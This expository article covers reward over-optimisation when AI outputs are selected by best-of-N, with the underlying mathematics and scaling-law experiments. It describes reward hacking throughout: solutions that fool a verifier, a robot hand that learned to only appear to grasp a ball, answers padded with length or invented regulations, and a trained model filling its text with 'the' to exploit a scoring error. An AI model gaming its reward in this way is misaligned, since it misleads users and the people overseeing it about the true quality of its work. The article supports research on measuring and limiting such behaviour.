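# Limiting reward over-optimisation when selecting among AI outputs

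## Choosing among AI outputs by a learned score

Best-of-N selection, also called rejection sampling or reranking, is a way to improve an AI system's outputs without changing the system. The base model, such as a language model, generates N candidate outputs for a request. A separate model, called a reward model, gives each candidate a numerical score, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

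The user wants an output with high true reward, such as a correct answer or a text that a careful reader would approve of, but the reward model only estimates that reward. This estimate is called the proxy score. A wider search finds more good candidates, but also more that merely score well. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means continuing to search for higher proxy scores past the point where true reward stops rising or starts to fall. Whether such a point exists, and where it lies, depends on how wide the search is and what kind of mistakes the score contains.

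This simple method performs well compared with more elaborate ones. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes WebGPT, a language model that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than using a version of WebGPT trained by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers. This may be partly because the 64 attempts together visited many more websites.

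### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models, someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The person prefers the second answer. The question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together make one training example.

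Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a formula for paired comparisons that goes back to the 1950s. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the whole network so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. For the South African pair, each training step raises the reward of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer. The step is large if the network scored the Zuma answer higher,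 and close to zero once the Ramaphosa answer is far ahead.

Only differences between scores are meaningful here. Adding five points to every answer's score changes none of the predicted choices, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. This is harmless for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the candidates. A more serious limit is that the comparisons determine scores only for answers similar to those people compared. An unusual answer's score is an extrapolation, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

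Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. The base model writes sixteen drafts, the reward model scores them, and the tenant sees the one with the highest score. If the annotators whose choices trained the reward model favoured courteous and thorough letters, the winning draft is probably courteous and thorough, and better than a single draft would have been. But it may also cite a housing regulation that does not exist, if such citations impressed annotators who never looked them up.

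### Why the winner's score is too high

Even an unbiased reward model will overrate the winning draft on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where organisations rank options by their estimated value. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each gets an unbiased estimate with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, although the option chosen is worth zero. Choosing the highest estimate creates the bias, because that estimate tends to have a positive error.

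The effect shrinks when the options differ more in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises some figures that a simulation error had made too small. The corrected average disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. At the wider spacing, the decision-maker finds the truly best option 92% of the time. Sixteen drafts of one letter by one model are probably closer in true value than that, so the disappointment from best-of-N is likely to be near the high end of the range.

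The curse distorts the forecast, but the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision itself can be sound. He also accepts the comparison with the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, where the contractor with the lowest bid has very likely underestimated the cost of the work.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards its prior expectation, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. If all candidates' scores are equally noisy, the same rule applies to every score and the same candidate wins, but if the noise differs, the winner can change. Suppose true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 across candidates. A draft that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1.5, while a draft that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 2.0. The second draft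 is the better choice, but plain best-of-N would select the first because its score is higher.

### Noise, and scores that fail at the extremes

So far the error has been the same kind of noise everywhere. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish this from a worse kind of error. (Goodhart’s law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In their regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus normal noise. A high measure then reflects both a high goal and a lucky error, so the goal falls predictably short of the measure. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

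In their extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. It can also happen because conditions change. For example, an anemometer that reads correctly in ordinary weather may read too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example closer to best-of-N. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, even when extra length no longer helps the reader.

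The difference matters a lot when deciding how many candidates to draw. Ordinary outputs are plentiful, so a fresh batch of human comparisons will show how noisy the scores are. But that batch may contain hardly any outputs from the extreme region, so a reward model can do well on it on average and still be badly wrong about the candidates that a wide search will find. The two variants are not always easy to tell apart in practice. An invented housing regulation looks like noise among sixteen drafts, but if the winner of ten thousand drafts is full of them, the score seems to have stopped tracking quality.

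### The case in which more search never hurts

Wide search looks reassuring when scoring errors are only ordinary noise, and much of the confidence in it rests on a model like this. Suppose a candidate's true reward and its scoring error are independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of N independent standard normal draws averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Multiplying these by √2 gives mean winning scores of 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58.

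How much of that is real? Gao and colleagues give the general formula. With both means at zero,

expected true reward at score s = s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

Here the fraction is one half. This also follows from symmetry, since true reward and error enter the sum in the same way and each accounts for half of it on average. The winner's mean true reward is therefore 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29.

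Going from one candidate to ten raises the true reward of the selected output by about 1.1 units, and the next two tenfold increases add about 0.7 and 0.5. The score's overstatement grows at the same rate as the true reward, so the score becomes a less accurate estimate even as the output improves. The pattern is the same with a poor reward model. If the error has nine times the variance of true reward, the winner among a thousand candidates has a mean score of about 10.2 and a true reward of only 1.0. That is less than half of what the better reward model achieved, but still more than a smaller search with the same poor model would give.

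The assumption of diminishing returns is that each tenfold increase in N adds less true reward than the one before, but true reward never falls. If it held, the only reason to stop searching would be the computation required. It requires errors in the proxy score to be normally distributed, independent of true reward and alike across the whole range of scores. Gao and colleagues note that under these conditions true reward must always rise with the proxy score. They measured a rise followed by a fall, so at least one condition failed in their experiments. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that even unbiased errors that are independent of true reward can produce very high scores with no gain in true reward if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

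### Measuring how far selection moves the output

A limit on search needs some measure of how hard the search is pushing. For best-of-N there is a neat way to get one, which is to forget the scores and look at ranks. Let u be the share of the base model's possible outputs for a request that score lower than a given candidate, so that a candidate with u = 0.99 beats 99% of them. If scores are continuous, with no ties, a single draw from the base model is equally likely to land at any rank between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws ranks below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

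N u^(N−1)

The winner comes from the top 1% of the base model's outputs about 10% of the time with N = 10, 63% of the time with N = 100 and almost always with N = 1,000. The density of rank under the base model is 1 everywhere, so the formula also gives the density ratio, which is how many times more likely selection makes an output at rank u.

Three common measures of the shift follow from the density ratio, N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that selection returns. The logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u, and the winner's log u averages −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N nats, using natural logarithms. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio over the base model's outputs, minus 1. Integrating N² u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1 gives N²/(2N−1), and subtracting 1 leaves (N−1)²/(2N−1). The third measure is the largest value of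 the ratio, which is N and occurs at u = 1.

| N | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 4.26 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 | 499 | 1,000 |

*The columns for score and true reward assume the normal example above. The other columns hold for any continuous score.*

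KL divergence grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by about four, and OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 candidates. The same increase from 10 to 1,000 multiplies both the chi-squared divergence and the largest density ratio by roughly a hundred.

Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', used the KL formula as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general it is only an upper bound, because a base model can produce the same output more than once. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula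 is nearly exact when repeats are rare, specifically when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long letters usually meet this condition at moderate N, but multiple-choice answers do not.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to more realistic reward models and to other measures, including chi-squared divergence. Another of these measures, the Rényi divergence, includes all three columns of the table as special cases once one takes logarithms. For N = 1,000, the KL divergence is 5.91, the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence is 6.2, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio is 6.9. The three measures give similar values for the size of the shift on this common scale, but they support different guarantees about the damage, depending on what one knows about the errors.

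Mroueh proves that selection can raise the average score by at most √(2σ² × KL) if the scores under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, where σ² is a variance that bounds the tails. The same inequality applies to the error. In the normal example, it limits the winner's mean error to 2.7 for N = 100 and 3.4 for N = 1,000; the actual values are 1.77 and 2.29. When the tails are this light, the logarithmic measure is the right one, and a wide search is as safe as that measure implies.

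Often, though, a developer knows only the typical size of the error on ordinary outputs. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the winner's mean error to the error's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This limit is 7 standard deviations at N = 100 and 22 at N = 1,000. The mean error in the normal example is far below these limits.

Rare faults with top scores come much closer to the worst case. Suppose one boiler letter in 10,000 contains an invented regulation that raises its score above that of every honest draft. The tenant receives such a letter whenever one is among the N candidates. The chance of this is 0.1% with N = 10, 1% with N = 100 and 9.5% with N = 1,000, so it grows almost in proportion to N. With N = 10,000 the chance is 63%, although the KL divergence rises only from 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 to 8.2.

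## Experiments that use a large reward model as the standard of truth

Researchers saw quality fall under heavy selection before anyone had measured the effect carefully. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected almost 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. They then used reinforcement learning to optimise a language model against an early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the optimisation. People compared the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

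The same team ran best-of-N with up to 2,048 candidates. For comparison, they also selected on ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human approval peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the learned reward models. They did not report the N at which selection by their reward models began to do harm. Best-of-2,048 is also milder than their reinforcement learning. It moves the output by at most 6.6 nats of KL divergence, while one of their trained models had moved by 250.

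*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) did find a point beyond which choosing among more solutions made results worse. One language model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and the team marked each solution by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict that mark. On new problems, a verifier with 6 billion parameters solved more as the number of solutions it chose among rose to 400 per problem, and fewer beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to a wide search eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier. The result doesn't depend on human preferences, because each final answer is either right or wrong.

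Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved results further. With 100 solutions, voting worked best among the top three to five, and with 3,200 it worked best among roughly the top 30. This fits a verifier whose very highest scores are unreliable, although a larger pool also contains more good solutions to include in the vote.

### Replacing the human judge

Finding a general rule requires measuring true quality at many values of N and for many reward models, which is expensive to do with human judges. Distinguishing a 62% preference rate from a 60% one takes more than 4,000 judgements per setting. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality instead of human judgements.

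The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The experiment defines its score as the true reward. A base model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing and training smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They could then select answers by proxy score and look up the winner's gold score without asking people to judge it.

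One pool of answers is enough for a whole curve. Sort a pool of T answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in position i wins a random draw of n answers if it is in the draw and the other n−1 all come from the i−1 positions below it. The probability of this is

C(i−1, n−1) / C(T, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the winner's expected gold score for any n up to T. The estimate is shakier at the far end of the curve, where almost all the weight falls on a few top answers.

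Gold scores change smoothly with the number of candidates only when averaged over many questions; on a single question, they can fall and then rise again. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among ten candidates, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, the top-ranked answer was a muddled one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was one about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

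### The best-of-N curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base model. Gao and colleagues found that the mean gold reward under best-of-N, measured from the base model's average, follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The first term, αd, is a steady gain with distance, and the second, βd², is a loss that starts small and grows faster. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.)

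As a made-up example, suppose the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes N of about 150 candidates. Half that distance, d = 1, takes about six candidates and already gives three quarters of the maximum gain. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 candidates, the gain has fallen back to three quarters of the maximum. With a curve like this, searching too widely wastes a lot of computation and loses part of the gain, but the average output stays better than an unselected one until d = 4, or about 24 million candidates.

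The steep start matches experience with human judges. In the WebGPT work, OpenAI found that even best-of-4 significantly boosted human preference. The distance d for four candidates is about 45% of the distance for 64.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and only then ran a search with up to 60,000 candidates. The formula predicted the new results well, which is the best evidence for it and counts for more than a close fit to points the researchers had already seen.

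The two constants also have a rough interpretation. In the normal example of the previous section, the winner's mean score grows roughly in proportion to d, and ordinary noise reduces that growth by a fixed fraction. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the amount by which α falls below the slope of the proxy score as the effect of noise, and β mostly as the effect of extremal error. Both constants change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, with β shrinking as the proxy grows. Researchers can therefore use a few small proxies to make a forecast for a larger one.

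Increasing the base model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked, so over-optimisation did not start earlier. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

More comparison data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

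### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, one small step after another, and the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for it has a different form:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold when d is very close to 0.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed something similar with human judges. At equal average proxy score, summaries from the two methods were about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. Some changes to a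 model add KL divergence without changing the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore of little use in choosing a limit for the other.

Developers commonly guard against over-optimisation in reinforcement learning by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths with a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping the training early, which can still help because stopping at the right moment avoids the decline in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

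The same rise and fall occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which train a language model directly on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, and models under loose KL limits performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well.

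### How data limits the useful amount of search

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the missing dependence on data. Its gold model is much larger, a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and its proxies start from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, a Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers, which were paired into 300 comparisons. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest one covered only two. They tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates, about 8 nats, on 128 other prompts.

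Their theory is deliberately simpler than any language model. Every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers before knowing which prompt will arrive. A selection rule then chooses among the relevant answers with the help of these comparisons. On average it may move at most K nats from a base rule that takes no account of rewards. Under these assumptions, selection can raise the mean true reward by at most

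σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The KL budget K and the data each set a ceiling, and the lower one applies. The KL ceiling, σ√(2K), has a short proof.

1. Let G be the chosen answer's true reward minus the overall mean. The base rule ignores rewards, so under it G is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, the average of e^(tG) is then e^(t²σ²/2). (If no answer is relevant to a prompt, G is zero by convention, which can only lower this average.)

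2. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) + log(average of e^f under Q). To see why, reweight Q in proportion to e^f and call the result Q′. Writing out the logarithms gives KL(P‖Q′) = KL(P‖Q) − (average of f under P) + log(average of e^f under Q). A KL divergence is never negative, and the inequality follows.

3. Let P describe the comparisons, the prompt, the rewards and the choice together under the selection rule, and let Q describe them under the base rule. The two differ only in how the choice comes about, so KL(P‖Q) is at most K. Putting f = tG gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and therefore gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

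4. This holds for every positive t, so one can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, which makes each of the two terms equal to σ√(K/2). Their sum is σ√(2K).

This is the inequality that limited the average score in the previous section, applied to true reward. If true reward is normally distributed, no reward model, however good, can raise its average by more than this limit within K nats.

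The data ceiling follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the mean. At best, selection finds the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, which gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The main weakness of this argument is its assumption that rewards are independent. A real reward model learns about new answers from their resemblance to old ones, and the theory accounts for this only through the single number p.

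### How well the data law fits

To test the data ceiling, Aouad and colleagues fitted a + b f(M) to each proxy's highest mean gold reward at any N, trying four functions f. They repeated this with noisy labels, which sometimes mark the gold model's less preferred answer as the winner, and with a second selection method called exponential tilting. Tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, picks an answer at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled proxy score. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function accounts for, in seven of their ten settings.

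| Proxy size | Labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
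| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly separate the square root of log M from log M itself, which does slightly better in both noisy settings with the smallest proxy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the paired tests of Aouad and colleagues do favour the square-root form. For the 0.6-billion proxy they found no significant difference. (Their abstract gives a range for R² of 97% to 99%, which describes only the settings with exact labels.)

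Ten points probably can't clearly distinguish growth in √(log M) from growth in log M, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the √(log M) curve differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The experiments give solid evidence that the best achievable reward grows very slowly with data, but the exact form rests mostly on the theory. The true rewards were also not quite normally distributed. In four prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values.

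Aouad and colleagues conclude from the two ceilings that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where pM is the amount of relevant comparison data. A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and they see a risk of over-optimising with a larger one. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many relevant comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates.

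That factor of ten is uncertain. To show that the upper bound is nearly attainable, the researchers have every pair compared within a fixed set of about √(2M) answers, and this scheme stops providing useful information at a budget of log(p√(2M)). That budget grows only half as fast with log M, and would justify about three times as many candidates for ten times the data. The researchers report a fit for the height of the peak but not for its location, so the experiments don't settle which rate is right. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so a developer could use the rule to adjust an N that already works when the dataset grows, but would have to find the first N in some other way. The reported peaks are also slightly higher than a developer should expect, because the researchers picked the best N for each proxy using gold scores, which an ordinary developer doesn't have.

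### When a wider search cannot lower true reward

Neither ceiling implies a decline in true reward. In the theory, a budget above log(pM) brings no further gain but does no harm, because the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparison data. Since this score is the correct conditional mean, a wider search can never lower true reward on average.

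Suppose each score is a conditional mean, the average true reward of answers with the same evidence behind them. Selection uses no information about true reward beyond the scores, so the winner's expected true reward equals its expected score. Adding candidates can only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged, and the same is true of the winner's expected true reward. The winner's score is no longer too high on average, because the conditional mean already includes the kind of correction that Smith and Winkler proposed.

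A fall in the average gold score therefore shows that the proxy was not a correct conditional mean. In the normal example, the score was twice the expected true reward everywhere, yet more search always helped because the candidates were in the right order on average. The curve can turn down only if, for some questions and some range of scores, the average true reward falls as the score rises. The reward models of Cobbe and colleagues and Gao and colleagues must have had such a range, probably near the highest scores, since the fall came late in the search.

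The guarantee holds only on average, so even a perfectly calibrated score will sometimes pick a worse answer from a larger pool than from a smaller one. The guarantee is also hard to obtain, because a wide search returns unusual answers whose scores are extrapolated from the training comparisons.

### Where gold scores and human judgement part

A gold model lets researchers measure the loss from learning a known standard imperfectly from a limited number of comparisons. The decline is not an artefact of this method, since Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human judges and Cobbe and colleagues saw it with exact answers. The location of the peak may be an artefact, because a small network can imitate a larger one of the same design more easily than it can imitate people, and Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 design for both. They name correlation between reward models as a reason their setting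 might not carry over to practice. The Llama gold model and Qwen proxies in the later experiments at least come from different families.

Exact labels also make the job easier. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with one another about which summary was better only 73% of the time. Aouad and colleagues came closer to human labelling by using noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the exact ones. But their noise is random and mostly affects close comparisons, whereas people also make systematic mistakes that don't average out with more labels of the same kind.

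Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their study. Human labels can differ from what people want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model trained on such labels would score the trick as a success. They also advise caution in extrapolating to more capable systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

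The riddle is a small example of this. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so it rated the result of the search with 30,000 candidates above the result of the search with ten, and few people would agree. Length is a more systematic case. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. If that reward model had been the gold standard, some of the padding that a wide search brings in would have counted as true quality.

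## Heavy-tailed scoring errors and the failure of a KL limit

Limiting a model's KL divergence from the base model also limits the mean scoring error if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection fails when the scores have heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that the chance multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws, the lognormal distribution and Student's t distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A language model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count scores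 as heavy-tailed in practice if the scores reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

### A huge score at almost no divergence

Suppose the chance that an output of the base model scores above s is 1/s², for any s above 1. The mean score is then 2, and one output in 10^12 scores above a million. If the model is then changed to produce such outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before, the mean score rises by about 2,000, because these outputs score two million on average.

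If a set of outputs has probability q under the base model and m after the change, and relative odds inside and outside the set stay the same, the KL divergence is

m log(m/q) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − q))

With m = 0.001 and q = 10^−12, this comes to about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two candidates. The high-scoring outputs have become a billion times likelier, but KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 21, weighted by 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

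A higher threshold gives the same gain with even less KL divergence. Moving one output in a million above a score of a billion also raises the mean by 2,000, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. In general, moving probability c/s above a threshold s raises the mean by roughly c or more, and the divergence is below (c/s) × log(1/q), where q is the base model's chance of scoring above s. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than s, so the divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, however large c is. With an exponential tail the divergence levels off, and with a normal tail it increases.

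The theorem about distributions of scores also applies to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time and the reward model scores the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

If true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence from the base model can barely change its mean. For example, if true reward is normal with standard deviation 1 under the base model, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change the mean by at most 0.2, and this bound shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This holds even if the error is not independent of true reward. To limit losses as well as gains, the lower tail must also be light. If a base model very rarely produces something enormously harmful, a KL limit may not bound the expected harm.

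By the theorem, such models exist within any KL limit, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think it likely will under a fixed KL cap, and explain why with a toy model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits a scoring error, and how extreme the exploit is. To make the exploit more extreme and stay within the cap, the model has to use less divergence on quality or on exploiting the error often. Lowering quality reduces the proxy score only a little, whereas exploiting the error less often reduces it a lot, so the model gives up quality first.

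They also produced the effect in training by adding an artificial error. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy score by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" occurred. The training software adjusted its penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the 1-billion-parameter model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, its answers were full of them and its proxy score passed a billion, an outcome that clipping the scores would have prevented.

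### Light tails help only if the error is independent

A KL penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues study a policy that maximises proxy score minus β times the KL divergence. They show that if true reward has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, the policy's mean true reward grows without limit as β shrinks.

The policy that maximises the penalised score multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). The score is true reward plus error, so this factor splits into one for true reward and one for the error. If the two are independent, the policy favours high true reward exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect score. This argument requires error tails lighter than every exponential. With exponentially distributed errors, the penalised score has no finite maximum once β is small enough, so no best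 policy exists.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post that preceded the paper, advises optimising without restraint when the error is independent and light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also conclude that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it.

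In the paper's counterexample, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact, except when true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. Yet a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from an output with true reward between −1 and 1 and a large positive error than from one with true reward above 6. Mean true reward is 0.74 among outputs that score above 1 and only 0.32 among those that score above 4. At higher scores the mean rises slowly towards 1, because outputs with true reward near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach them. (The paper gives the limit as 0.) If the error were independent of true reward, the mean would grow without limit.

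Other kinds of dependence between true reward and error can be harmless or much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when the two are jointly normal and correlated, true reward still rises with the score as long as true reward varies more than the error. If the error varies more, true reward can fall as the score rises. For example, if true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.75, their formula gives an average fall in true reward of 0.25 points for each extra point of score. They also construct a case in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where true reward is small, and selection drives true reward to its minimum. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find that even normal noise can make best-of-N worse than random choice when the noise is greatest at low true reward.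 *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports a similar decline with normally distributed scores when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

### Why a cap on candidates protects better

Best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. In the power-law example, outputs that score above a million have a base probability of 10^−12, so with N = 1,000 the user has a one-in-a-billion chance of receiving one. Raising that chance to the example's 0.1% would take a billion candidates, and such outputs become the usual result only as N nears 10^12.

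A KL limit is far looser than a cap on N. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and within that limit, 11% of a differently trained model's outputs could score above a trillion. A developer who caps N at 1,000 rules this out without knowing anything about the scoring errors.

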